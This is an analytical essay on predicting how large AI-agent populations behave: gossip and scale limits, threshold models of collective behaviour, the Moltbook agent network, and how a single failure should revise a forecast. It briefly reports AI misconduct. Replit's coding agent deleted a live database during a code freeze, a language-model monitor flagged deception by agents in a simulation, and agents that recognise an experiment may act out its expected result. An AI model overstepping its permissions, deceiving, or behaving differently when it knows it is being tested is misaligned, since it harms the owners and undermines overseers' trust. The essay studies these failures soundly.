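Measuring a complete response is unnecessary if the designer needs to know only whether one mechanism will survive as the population grows. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, propose an audit based on this equation:

*E*(*N*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q<sub>j</sub>*(*N*) × Δ<sub>*j*</sub>(*N*) + interactions

Here *E*(*N*) is the difference in behaviour between a population of *N* agents with the mechanism and an otherwise identical population without it. Each *j* is a pathway by which the mechanism can affect a decision. The exposure *q<sub>j</sub>* is the share of decisions the pathway reaches, and Δ<sub>*j*</sub> is how much it changes those decisions. The last term covers pathways that alter each other's effects. For example, gossip has no further effect on an agent that has already read the same news on a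 public noticeboard.

Exposure can often be calculated from a program's code. The change in behaviour can also be calculated from the code if the agents follow simple rules. If they run on a language model, the change can be measured by testing one agent at a time.

One of Wu and Xiao's examples is a game in which simple programmed agents decide whether to give something to a partner. An agent whose partner gives nothing tells four randomly chosen others. Agents normally give 65 per cent of the time on average, but only a fifth as often to someone they have heard a report about. One report therefore lowers the chance of giving by 52 percentage points. In this version nobody reforms after being punished, so gossip only reduces giving. Multiplying 52 points by the share of decisions that a report reaches gives the expected effect:

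| How reports spread | Decisions reached | Calculated change in giving | Simulated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately, 10 agents | 75% | −39 points | −39 points |
| Privately, 1,000 agents | 1.3% | −0.7 points | −0.7 points |
| Public record, any tested size | about 93% | −48 points | about −48 points |

The agents respond to a report exactly the same way in all three cases. Gossip fails in the large population because almost no agent has heard anything about the partner it meets, and a public record fixes this.

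Part of this agreement is also guaranteed by arithmetic. Once exposure has been measured in a simulation, the multiplication has to give the right effect, because the average over all decisions is the weighted average of those a report reached and those it didn't. Only the exposure has to be predicted, and it can be estimated from the rules. An agent refuses to give about 35 per cent of the time, each refusal produces four reports, and a report lasts about ten rounds, so at any moment about 14 other agents hold a report about a given agent. That is 1.4 per cent of the 999 possible partners, close to the simulated 1.3 per cent.

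The same reasoning predicts the population size at which gossip stops working. This critical size should be proportional to the number of agents each report reaches multiplied by how long the report lasts. Wu and Xiao found that gossip failed at the same size, about 63 agents, whether each report reached six agents and lasted ten rounds or reached three agents and lasted twenty. Across all the settings, the critical size grew as the product to the power 1.00 (interval 0.97 to 1.04).

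The first attempt had failed. Its agents could remember only 20 reports, and the exponent was 0.245, so doubling the product raised the critical size by only about 19 per cent. A likely reason is that new reports pushed out old ones. If an agent with room for 20 reports receives two each round, a report that would have lasted ten rounds lasts about five. But the successful version changed both the memory limit and the definition of failure, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

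### What language models do with a report

The code shows what information a language model receives, but not how the model will use it. Wu and Xiao therefore tested models on single decisions in a similar game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave to a partner it knew nothing about, and never gave after one report that the partner had refused someone else. The same report about a third person made no difference. Five of the six model set-ups they tested responded in the same direction, though to different degrees.

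The effect of population size depended on how the message was worded. Wu and Xiao detected no effect of the stated population size when a message gave only the number of complaints about a partner, but a clear effect when it added a percentage. DeepSeek with reasoning switched on never gave to a partner whom 3 of 8 participants (37.5 per cent) had reported, but gave 88 per cent of the time when 3 of 1,000 (0.3 per cent) had. The two sets of messages also differed in tone, so the percentage may not be the only cause. Designers should still test agents with the exact display they will see, because "40 agents are waiting" and "0.4 per cent of agents are waiting" could lead to different behaviour at the same load.

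Wu and Xiao also ran small societies of language-model agents, in which gossip led to ten punishments among eight agents but reached none of 945 decisions among 64. With the final round left out, the audit's sum matched the total effect exactly at both sizes, but both numbers were zero among 64 agents, which makes the confirmation weaker. They also had to script one agent to misbehave, because in earlier full games the language models had nearly all made the same choice in every round but the last, whatever the payoffs, so there was no bad behaviour to punish.

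### Predictions that held and predictions that failed

Wu and Xiao recorded predictions before running many of their tests, including some on software they had not written. For a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they predicted that a payoff advantage would turn into a disadvantage between 20 and 40 players, as each player's fixed allowance of turns was spread over more opponents. They then recorded exact predictions of 20 values for a new set of conditions, and all 20 were right. The program involves no chance, so their accuracy shows that they understood the code, not that they could forecast an uncertain outcome.

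They did less well on a published model of agents with limited memory, predicting the right kind of change but at a population too small by a factor of 2 to 2.5. For a grid of language-model agents, they declined to forecast the overall outcome because nobody had measured how strongly neighbours influenced one another.

Wu and Xiao tested whether two model families respond to the percentage of participants who have reported a partner, with mixed results. They predicted that DeepSeek would give to a partner with three reports 40 per cent of the time when the stated population was 40, and 68 per cent of the time when it was 200. The actual rates were 50 and 71 per cent, within the 20 points allowed either way. They also predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would respond about equally at every stated size, but this prediction failed all four of its criteria. In further tests, Sonnet reacted sharply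 once the percentage was high enough. It never gave to a partner whom 25 of 40 participants had reported, but gave 96 per cent of the time when 25 of 200 had done so.

These two results come from a mixed set. Wu and Xiao also list twelve predictions or tests that failed, were inconclusive or turned out to be badly designed. Reporting these makes their successes easier to trust, but they kept the predictions in their own log rather than registering them with an outside body.

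A correct measurement can also go out of date. Agents' rate of giving to unknown partners rose from about 60 to 93 per cent within days, although the model's name had not changed. If agents still never gave to a partner with a bad report, each bad report would now reduce giving by about 93 percentage points instead of 60, and a forecast of gossip's effect based on the earlier rate would be about a third too low. The direction of the effect was more stable, so a forecast that a public record will preserve punishment may stay correct for longer than a forecast of how much punishment there will be.

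The audit also depends on finding every pathway. If agents pass on gossip they have heard, a report may reach far more than four others, and exposure may not fall as the population grows. A gap between the calculated and actual effects can reveal a missing pathway, but only after someone has run the large system. Wu and Xiao's rule of refusing to forecast when a pathway's effect is unknown does not guard against pathways that nobody has thought of.

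### Forecasts that would test the method

A proper test would use deployed agents, with their usual memories and tools, and outcomes that the measurements don't already guarantee. On a platform where agents share posts, for example, researchers could measure single agents' responses, then forecast the chance that each of several hundred new posts will reach half of the accounts. They would register these forecasts with an outside body before the posts appeared. To show that the measurements are worth making, the forecasts would have to be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as those based on the share of similar posts that spread in the past or on a trend from smaller groups.

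Forecasting the effect of a deliberate change would be even more informative. The platform could replace "20 of your contacts shared this" with a percentage in some randomly chosen, separate communities. Past cascades contain no evidence about the new display, but researchers can show it to single agents and calculate the difference it should make. If their predictions were correct for many posts, luck or a general trend would be an unlikely explanation.

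Scoring the forecasts needs care because the same population can end in different ways. Itkin describes a population that ends at +1 nine times out of ten and at −1 otherwise. Its true average is 0.8, but forecasting that average gives a larger typical error than always forecasting +1, which ignores the risk. Researchers should therefore forecast probabilities for the possible outcomes and score those. They should also count the cases they declined to forecast, since a method that is accurate only for easy systems would be little use to the designer.

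The designer could run a test like this during a gradual release to 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 agents. Before each stage, they would measure single agents again and forecast the peak load, keeping the original forecast for comparison. If only the updated forecast is right, the agents have changed since the first measurements. If both forecasts are wrong but the agents still respond to each reading as measured, the calculation has left something out, and the designer should find it before adding more agents.

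## What aggregate statistics show about collective behaviour

During a gradual release, the designer will mostly watch figures that summarise all the agents, such as the average number of requests or the share of agents that hold back. Even accurate figures can be a poor guide to what the population will do next.

### Two crowds that differ by one person

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described an imaginary crowd of 100 people deciding whether to riot. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins. Each new rioter brings in the next, until all 100 are rioting.

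If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still throws a stone, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a riot to reach all N members of a crowd. For every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. If this is false for any L, the riot stops at the lowest such L, with L people rioting. In the second crowd it stops at one rioter, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

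A crowd that is more willing to riot on average can even be less likely to do so. If all 100 people had a threshold of 1, their average threshold would be far lower than that of Granovetter's first crowd, but no one would riot, because each person would be waiting for someone else to start.

Reasoning backwards from the outcome to the people is just as risky, and Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A witness might well describe the first crowd as a hundred hotheads and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker, although the two crowds share 99 members.

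### A little randomness

Granovetter's people never act before their threshold or hesitate after it. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this strict rule with a probability. If L per cent of the crowd is rioting, a person with a threshold of T per cent riots in the next step with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>*m*(T − L)</sup>),

where *m* measures how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With *m* = 0.2, a person riots half the time when the riot is exactly at their threshold, 12 per cent of the time when it is 10 points short, and less than 1 per cent of the time when it is 25 points short. On average, people depart from Granovetter's rule about 3 per cent of the time. They can also stop rioting.

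Macy and Evtushenko then drew 100 crowds of 100 people from a population whose thresholds followed a bell curve, with an average of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 12.2. Granovetter had found that outcomes were especially sensitive at these values. With strict thresholds, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds and the riot failed in the rest, so the final share of rioters had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across crowds. With *m* = 0.2, everyone was rioting within 25 steps in practically every crowd.

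Applying both rules to a very large crowd shows why. Under the strict rule, about 2 per cent of people start at once. The riot then grows slowly to about 6 per cent, where the number of people ready to riot almost exactly equals the number already rioting. In a sample of 100, the absence of one or two people with low thresholds can stop it there. Under the looser rule, the share rioting rises from 5 per cent in the first step to 9, 15, 25, 49 and then 94 per cent. Enough people act early by chance to carry the riot past the point where it stalls under the strict rule.

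Randomness reduces variation in the outcome much more in large crowds. When Macy and Evtushenko reduced the crowd to ten people but kept the thresholds the same as a share of the crowd, randomness lowered the standard deviation of the outcome only from about 27 points to 21. Among 1,000 people, it fell from 41 points to zero within ten steps. A small crowd is more likely to have a wide gap between thresholds, and it has fewer people who might bridge that gap by acting before their thresholds are met.

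In a large crowd, someone could forecast the outcome from the average threshold, the spread of thresholds and the amount of randomness, without knowing each person's threshold. The average alone is not enough. If everyone had a threshold of exactly 25 per cent, the same randomness would leave fewer than 1 per cent of a large crowd rioting at any time, because nobody would be easy to provoke. This matters to the designer because 10,000 copies of one language model may be much more alike than 10,000 people.

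Randomness helped less in Granovetter's evenly spaced crowd with one threshold missing at random, where it made the average outcome only a modestly better guide to any particular crowd. It also made some crowds harder to forecast. These had so few people with low thresholds that they reliably failed to riot under the strict rule, but with randomness somebody occasionally started a riot. In all these simulations, everyone could see the whole crowd. Granovetter pointed out that when people see only their acquaintances, who knows whom can matter more than anyone's preferences.

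Agents that run on a language model choose partly at random, so they resemble Macy and Evtushenko's crowd more than Granovetter's. If the agents instead follow a coded rule, such as "stop holding back once 30 per cent of the others have", the designer needs to know every agent's threshold.

### What group averages say about individuals

In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson pointed out that American states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than native-born Americans. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where most people could read. Inferring from the state averages that immigrants were more literate would be an example of what researchers now call the *ecological fallacy*, drawing conclusions about individuals from differences between groups.

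The designer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose two services have 100 agents each, and some of the agents remember earlier sessions. This invented table shows how many took more than their fair share:

| | Agents with memory | Agents without memory | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |
| Service B | 18 of 60 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
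| Both | 30 of 80 (38%) | 26 of 120 (22%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |

In both service A and service B, agents with memory overuse the service far more often than agents without memory. The totals for each service seem to show the opposite, because service B has three times as many agents with memory as service A and much less overuse. Something else about service B, perhaps a clearer warning, must be reducing overuse by both kinds of agent.

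The reverse of the ecological fallacy is to treat a population as a scaled-up version of its average member, for example by predicting a riot from people's average threshold for joining in, or a cascade on a network from the agents' average response. To avoid the ecological fallacy, the designer has to record each agent's behaviour together with its characteristics. Even complete records of individuals won't prevent the reverse error unless the designer also works out how the agents affect one another.

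### A social network of AI agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has given researchers millions of posts to test such inferences on. It works like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, a free program that prompts an agent at intervals to check the site. The people who install the agents write their instructions and can also tell them what to post.

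Many of Moltbook's aggregate statistics resemble those of human social networks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed the platform's first eight months, covering 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 agents. A small number of communities attracted most of the posts, and a few posts attracted very large discussions. The rate of new comments on a post fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as on Twitter. Upvotes clearly differed. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many.

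Other researchers saw signs of shared norms. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, sorted the posts in each of 189 communities into clusters of similar posts and used a language model to judge whether each cluster followed a clear convention. At least one cluster did in 130 of the communities. When automated posts about a new digital token flooded the site, agents in communities unconnected with cryptocurrency wrote 886 posts discussing them, including 305 complaints. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that potentially risky instructions were more likely to attract replies that enforced norms.

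Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached a very different conclusion. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that the daily average soon became almost constant. Individual posts remained as varied as before, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it, so the steady average doesn't show that the agents were settling on common interests. A daily average over tens of thousands of posts would be steady even if no agent ever read another's, because the differences between posts would cancel out.

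Li and colleagues also tested for influence directly. They divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether the next batch was closer to the posts with the most votes than to those with the fewest. It was no closer than when they shuffled the votes at random. After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day.

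Feng and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that agents respond strongly to votes. After their most upvoted post, 71 per cent of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their own profile descriptions. But agents were drifting away from their descriptions over time anyway, and Feng and colleagues did not compare the change with what followed an ordinary post. Li and colleagues' test is better evidence on this point because the shuffled votes provide a proper comparison. A small minority of agents could still have adapted, since they would barely affect the overall result.

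The evidence for norms also has other possible explanations. The token posts all used a fixed, machine-readable format, so the agents posting them were following a script. These posts made up 57 per cent of all posts in Feng and colleagues' data, and some of the clusters counted as norms consisted almost entirely of them. The complaints are better evidence that agents react to what they read, but a language model trained on human forums might object to spam on its first visit, without having picked up any norm from Moltbook.

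### What goes into an average

Some figures about Moltbook appear to conflict only because they cover different cases. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 86 per cent of threads with any comments, nobody replied to a comment. De Marzo and colleagues found this in only 13 per cent of discussions, but they considered only those with at least 25 comments. The typical thread in the first dataset had just two commenters, and a thread with one comment cannot contain a reply to another comment. Either figure could be misleading if taken to describe Moltbook conversations in general.

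A few extreme cases can also dominate an average. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam programs had flooded 0.8 per cent of posts with about 10 million comments, roughly half of the total. The average post has 4.7 comments with those posts included and about 2.3 without them.

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculate that when one agent on Moltbook had commented on another's content, the second had reciprocated in only 3.3 per cent of cases, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) describes most exchanges on Moltbook as closer to broadcasts than to conversations. The distribution of popularity on a site can therefore resemble that of a human platform even when very few of its exchanges resemble human conversation.

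A sudden change in a total can come from a change to the agents' shared instructions rather than from a collective decision. Moltbook's agents regularly fetch a file of instructions from the site and follow them. After the site redesigned this file in March, the number of posts per day halved. Every agent had received the same new instructions, but on a graph the drop might look like a loss of interest spreading from agent to agent.

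### Who was posting

The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered on Moltbook, an average of 88 each. This is a reason to doubt the many commentators who took the site's most famous episodes as evidence of spontaneous behaviour by AI. Those episodes included posts about machine consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism.

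Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' using the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any time. Ning Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between each account's posts by their average, and classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent human-influenced and 29.9 per cent unclear. The remaining accounts, 82 per cent of the total, had posted too little to classify.

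These shares depend heavily on the assumption that autonomous agents post regularly. An agent might wake every four hours and decide at random whether to post. If it posts half the time, its score is about 0.71, which counts as unclear. If it posts one time in ten, its score is 0.95. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous, even though no person intervened.

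Zerhoudi and colleagues add to this doubt with their finding that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their study had irregular timing when they counted posts and comments together. Yet these accounts typically acted every few minutes or faster, and one had a median interval of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is too fast for a person. Such accounts are certainly automated, though they may be carrying out a person's plan.

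Ning Li's main check on the classification was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 88 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 37 per cent overall. Ning Li concludes that human-operated accounts came back first. But Ning Li also reports that the share of accounts with regular timing rose from 9 per cent before the shutdown to 48 per cent in the days after it, and attributes the rise to automated agents coming back first. The two explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown is weak support for the classification.

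Ning Li also traced six viral episodes to the first account that posted about each. None clearly began with an autonomous agent. Three, including the posts about consciousness and Crustafarianism, began with accounts with irregular timing, and the anti-human manifestos began with an account whose timing was ambiguous. Li could not classify the other two accounts by timing, though one of those episodes, in which agents talked about "my human", used a phrase from the site's own instructions.

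This result could easily have arisen by chance. Only 15.3 per cent of classifiable accounts looked autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time. Ning Li adds that anti-human posts became one-seventh as common after the shutdown, which suggests that people had been promoting them. However, "my human" posts also became a quarter as common, and Ning Li attributes those to the site's instructions rather than to people.

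The study therefore gives good reason to reject confident claims that these episodes arose spontaneously, but it doesn't establish that people wrote them. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that a single post's text, timing, community, votes and replies cannot settle the question, because an owner can always give an agent private instructions.

### One pattern, several causes

Different processes can produce the same statistic, even when every participant is an autonomous agent. The shape of Moltbook's discussions is an example. A discussion's depth is its longest chain of replies, and its width is the largest number of comments at any one level. On Moltbook, as on Reddit and Twitter, depth multiplied by width is roughly proportional to the number of comments.

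Critical branching, a process in which each comment attracts one reply on average, would produce exactly this relationship. Under that process, depth and width would each grow with the square root of the number of comments, so both would double between a discussion of 25 comments and one of 100. De Marzo and colleagues measured depth and width separately, and by their figures depth grows by only about 15 per cent over that range, while width more than quadruples. Large discussions on Moltbook consist mostly of direct replies to the original post, so critical branching cannot be the explanation, although the combined statistic fits it well.

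When a few pages or posts attract most of the attention, a common explanation is that newcomers prefer whatever is already popular. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) tested this explanation on a different site in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. In June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and began using it to help one another. They crowded onto a few pages. The wiki showed visitors a list of recent edits, and the researchers could reconstruct from its records what was on that list whenever an agent chose a page.

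Among pages with similar numbers of earlier visitors, agents were about eight times as likely to choose one that filled ten of the last 100 lines on the list as one that filled a single line. Among equally visible pages, the first few visitors roughly doubled a page's chances of being chosen, but further visitors, up to 50, made no difference. The agents were mainly following recent activity rather than long-term popularity.

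The researchers then simulated agents that started a new page 26 per cent of the time and otherwise picked a line at random from the list of the last 100 edits. In the simulation, 8.4 per cent of pages attracted at least ten agents, compared with 9.7 per cent on the real wiki. Because each edit puts its page back at the top of the list, a page that agents have just chosen is likely to attract more of them, even if no agent prefers popular pages.

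The cause matters more than the statistic to anyone running such a site. If agents follow recent edits, an operator can relieve a crowded page by removing it from the list of recent edits, but if they prefer pages with a long history of visitors, they will keep looking for that page.

### Records that would tell the causes apart

The wiki shows the value of knowing what each agent could see before it acted. On Moltbook, Feng and colleagues found that 13.7 per cent of comments were hostile when the original post was hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent otherwise. They interpret this as contagion, but a divisive topic or one owner running several of the accounts could also make both the post and the comments hostile. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that a reply is evidence that agents conversed, but not that one agent's sentiment caused another's.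 It recommends comparing each agent with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between agents, and running simulations that vary the prompts, models, memory and rules of interaction.

Random assignment would be better still. Researchers could show agents the same post with either a friendly or a hostile first comment, chosen at random, and compare the replies. Lev Muchnik and colleagues did something similar with people in 2013. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, one randomly assigned upvote in that experiment made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely. Because the assignment was random, differences in quality between items could not explain the result.

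Determining who is posting requires a different kind of record. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, so a sample of owners could share logs showing whether a scheduled check or a person's message prompted each post. Researchers could then measure how often classifications based on timing are wrong and correct the estimated shares.

The designer controls the service and can collect most of this data from the start. For each decision, the service can store the load reading the agent saw, any messages it had received, the version of its instructions and whether it held back. The designer could also vary the reading slightly for a random 1 per cent of the agents. If agents shown a higher load hold back no more often than the rest, the reading does not restrain them, and the designer should not count on it to restrain 10,000 agents.

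## What one counterexample does to a general claim

Suppose that in the designer's 101st run with eight agents, all eight draw heavily on the service at the same moment and it stalls. How much this matters depends on what the designer had claimed.

| Claim about groups of eight | What one stalled run does to it |
|---|---|
| They always cooperate | Refutes it |
| They usually cooperate (in at least 95% of runs) | Barely changes its probability |
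| They can never stall the service | Refutes it, even if somebody set out to cause the stall |
| They cooperate while the load reading is accurate | Refutes it if the reading was accurate, and otherwise leaves it standing |

To put numbers on "usually", suppose someone began by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After 100 clean runs, they would be 99.4 per cent sure that the rate is below 5 per cent. After the stalled run, they would still be 96.6 per cent sure.

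A single counterexample refutes a claim that something can never happen, so someone who wants to disprove it may look for one in the most hostile conditions they can devise. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents eleven case studies from two weeks in which twenty researchers interacted with AI agents. The case studies show that the failures they describe are possible, but not how common they are.

### Popper's asymmetry

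The difference between proving and refuting is central to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that no number of observations can prove a universal statement, because the next case may be an exception, whereas one contrary observation contradicts it. The reverse is true of claims about existence. One black swan proves that black swans exist, but no amount of fruitless searching proves that they don't.

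Claims about rates fit neither pattern. "These agents cooperate 99 per cent of the time" is logically consistent with 100 failures in a row, though such a run would be extremely improbable. Popper recognised this and proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. The designer's single failure is not nearly improbable enough, because if groups failed 1 per cent of the time, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure in 101 runs.

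Popper thought scientists should abandon a theory only when they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it, not because of one stray report. A designer who sees a service stall once should therefore try to make it stall again.

### Which assumption failed

Suppose the group stalls again. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. To predict from "groups of eight always cooperate" that run 101 would succeed, we also had to assume that the agents were running the same version of the model as before, the load reading was accurate, and the monitoring software recorded events correctly. The stall shows that the general claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which.

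Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier attributed the discrepancy to an unknown planet. Observers soon found Neptune close to where he had predicted. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody ever found the extra planet. In 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Astronomers couldn't have worked out by logic alone that an unseen planet explained the first discrepancy but not the second.

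Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a broken watch apart and examine each piece. A software designer is closer to the watchmaker, because they can restore the old model version, or replace the load reading with one known to be correct, and run the same group of agents again.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) applies this approach to accidents with AI agents. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of another company, SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. A deletion could result from a careless model, excessive permissions or a misunderstood task, and each needs a different fix. According to the original report, the cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. The project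 uses specialised agents to find such reports, record the cause given in each, and test that cause by rerunning the incident. Agents repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent in the controls.

These rates are much more useful than the original anecdotes. They also show the risk of giving up on a reproduction too early. If the true chance of a repeat were 18 per cent, an engineer who reran an incident five times would see no repeat 37 per cent of the time. The engineer would need 16 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

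### Restricting a claim honestly

Once the designer knows what went wrong, they may want to keep the claim and add an exception. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied when this is legitimate, and his best-known example comes from geometry. Leonhard Euler noticed in the eighteenth century that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2 for many solids with flat faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

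In *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos has a class of imaginary students argue about how to respond to the hollow cube. One response is to declare that it isn't a proper solid. Lakatos called this *monster-barring*, and it can rescue any claim, since its defenders can redefine their terms whenever a counterexample turns up. A more respectable response is to restrict the claim to solids without dents or holes, for which the formula holds. This gives up too much, because the formula also works for a cube with a notch cut out of one corner.

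Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that fails. A standard proof of Euler's formula for polyhedra removes one face of the solid and stretches the rest out flat. This is impossible with a hollow cube, because its inner surface is not connected to its outer one. Restricting the formula to solids that can be flattened this way explains the exception and identifies other solids for which the proof won't work.

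In later work, Lakatos applied a similar standard to science. A change to a theory is progress if it correctly predicts something new. A series of changes that only explain away past failures is a sign of decline. By this standard, Le Verrier's proposal about Uranus was clear progress. His proposal about Mercury was a fair attempt, and would have become evasive only if astronomers had kept inventing reasons why nobody could see the planet he proposed.

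Suppose the designer discovers that the load reading had frozen during run 101. The designer could narrow the claim to "groups of eight cooperate as long as the reading is less than ten seconds old", then test it by freezing the reading on purpose in 20 new runs and seeing whether the service stalls. Adding "except in run 101" to the original claim, or saying that agents who stall a service were never the cooperative kind, would be worthless because neither gives the designer anything new to test. Wu and Xiao narrowed a claim by testing after their prediction about Claude Sonnet 5 failed. They ran further tests to find out when the model does react to a percentage.

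Even an honest restriction makes a claim harder to apply. The designer wants to know how 10,000 agents will behave, and now has to find out how old the load reading will be when 10,000 agents are requesting it. If the reading often takes more than ten seconds to update, the narrower claim may be true but not apply to the system the designer plans to release.

### How far one failure should move a forecast

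Probability theory gives a more graded answer than "refuted" or "not refuted". Suppose the designer uses Haldane's version of the rule of succession, with even odds between "never fails" and an unknown failure rate, all rates being equally likely. After the 100 clean runs, the probability of "never fails" is 101/102.

The next run can fail only if "never fails" is false, which has a probability of 1/102. If it is false, Laplace's rule gives the next run a 1/102 chance of failing. The overall probability that the next run fails is therefore 1/102 × 1/102 = 1/10,404, or about 0.0001.

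Then run 101 fails. The probability of "never fails" drops to zero, leaving only the hypothesis that the system fails at some unknown rate. With one failure in 101 runs, by the rule of succession, the chance that the next run fails is (1 + 1)/(101 + 2) = 2/103, or 1.9 per cent. This is about 200 times the designer's estimate before the failure.

A colleague who had never taken "never fails" seriously, and held only the unknown-rate hypothesis, would have estimated the risk at 1/102 before the failure and 2/103 after it, so the estimate would have roughly doubled. The designer and the colleague now agree exactly. The designer's estimate rose much more because the designer's prior had kept it so low before the failure. It is accurate to say both that the risk is two hundred times higher than the designer thought and that it is still under 2 per cent.

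The second description is usually more useful for making a decision. If the designer splits the 10,000 agents into 1,250 separate groups of eight, the new estimate implies that about 24 groups will stall, whereas the colleague had expected about a dozen. A business that could cope with a dozen stalls can probably cope with 24. Before the failure, however, the designer would have put the chance of any stall among the 1,250 groups at just under 1 per cent, so a plan that relied on having no stalls has to change.

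Another 100 clean runs would bring the estimated failure rate back down to just under 1 per cent, but no number of clean runs could make "never fails" true.

A single run can be even more informative when it is the first at a new size. The 100 small runs could not change the designer's even odds that groups of eight and a system of 10,000 share one success rate. If all 100 small runs have succeeded, a success in the first large run raises the probability of a shared rate from 50 to 66 per cent. A failure lowers it to 2 per cent, because a failure would be very surprising if the large system were as reliable as the small groups. If the small groups had failed half the time, a failure in the large system would have been unsurprising, and only weak evidence about whether size matters.

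### When the report may be wrong

All of this assumes that run 101 really did fail. Suppose the designer has only an alarm from monitoring software that detects every real failure but also raises a false alarm in one clean run out of 1,000. Before the alarm, the designer thought the probability of a real failure was about 0.0001. A false alarm was about ten times as likely, so the probability that the failure was real is only about 9 per cent.

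The alarm still matters, but much less than a confirmed failure would. The probability of "never fails" falls from 99 per cent to 90 per cent, rather than to zero. The estimated risk for the next run rises to about 0.18 per cent, 19 times the earlier figure rather than 200 times.

A colleague who had expected a failure about once in 100 runs should be 91 per cent sure that the alarm is genuine. The colleague's estimate of the failure rate rises to 1.85 per cent, almost as high as if the alarm were certainly genuine. Two reasonable people with different prior expectations can therefore look at the same alarm and reach opposite conclusions about whether a failure occurred.

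The designer still can't dismiss alarms indefinitely. If run 102 also sets off an alarm, the probability of "never fails" drops to 32 per cent. It is usually quicker to investigate the first alarm. Suppose an engineer who reads the logs always confirms a real failure and wrongly confirms a false alarm one time in 20. If the engineer confirms the first alarm, the designer's probability that it was real rises from 9 to 66 per cent.

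False alarms about AI agents can be far more common than one in 1,000. In the Emergence World experiment, a language model searched everything the agents did for signs of deception. It flagged 52 cases in three of the towns, one run by Gemini, one by Grok and one by a mixture of models. Akkil and colleagues checked these cases against the simulation's records and confirmed 21. Another 14 were not deception, and in some of these the language model had mistaken a truthful report of theft or arson for a lie. They could not check the remaining 17. In the viral Moltbook episodes, everyone accepted that the posts existed, but there was doubt about whether an AI agent had come up with them.

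### Published effects that weakened

*The PIMMUR Principles* (September 2026 version) audits 576 studies from 350 papers in which language-model agents display social behaviour. It applies six standards, whose initials form the name. Agents should have varied *profiles*, *interact* with one another, and have a *memory* of earlier rounds. The instructions should exert *minimal control* over the result, the agents should be *unaware* of what the experiment is about, and researchers should compare the outcome with *real* human data rather than a theoretical model.

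The audit found that 91.1 per cent of the studies broke at least one of these principles, and only 14 studies met all six. Most had varied, interacting agents with memories, but fewer than half met the principles for control, awareness or realism. When six recent language models read the studies' instructions, they correctly identified the experiment 65.2 per cent of the time. An agent that recognises a famous experiment may act out the textbook result.

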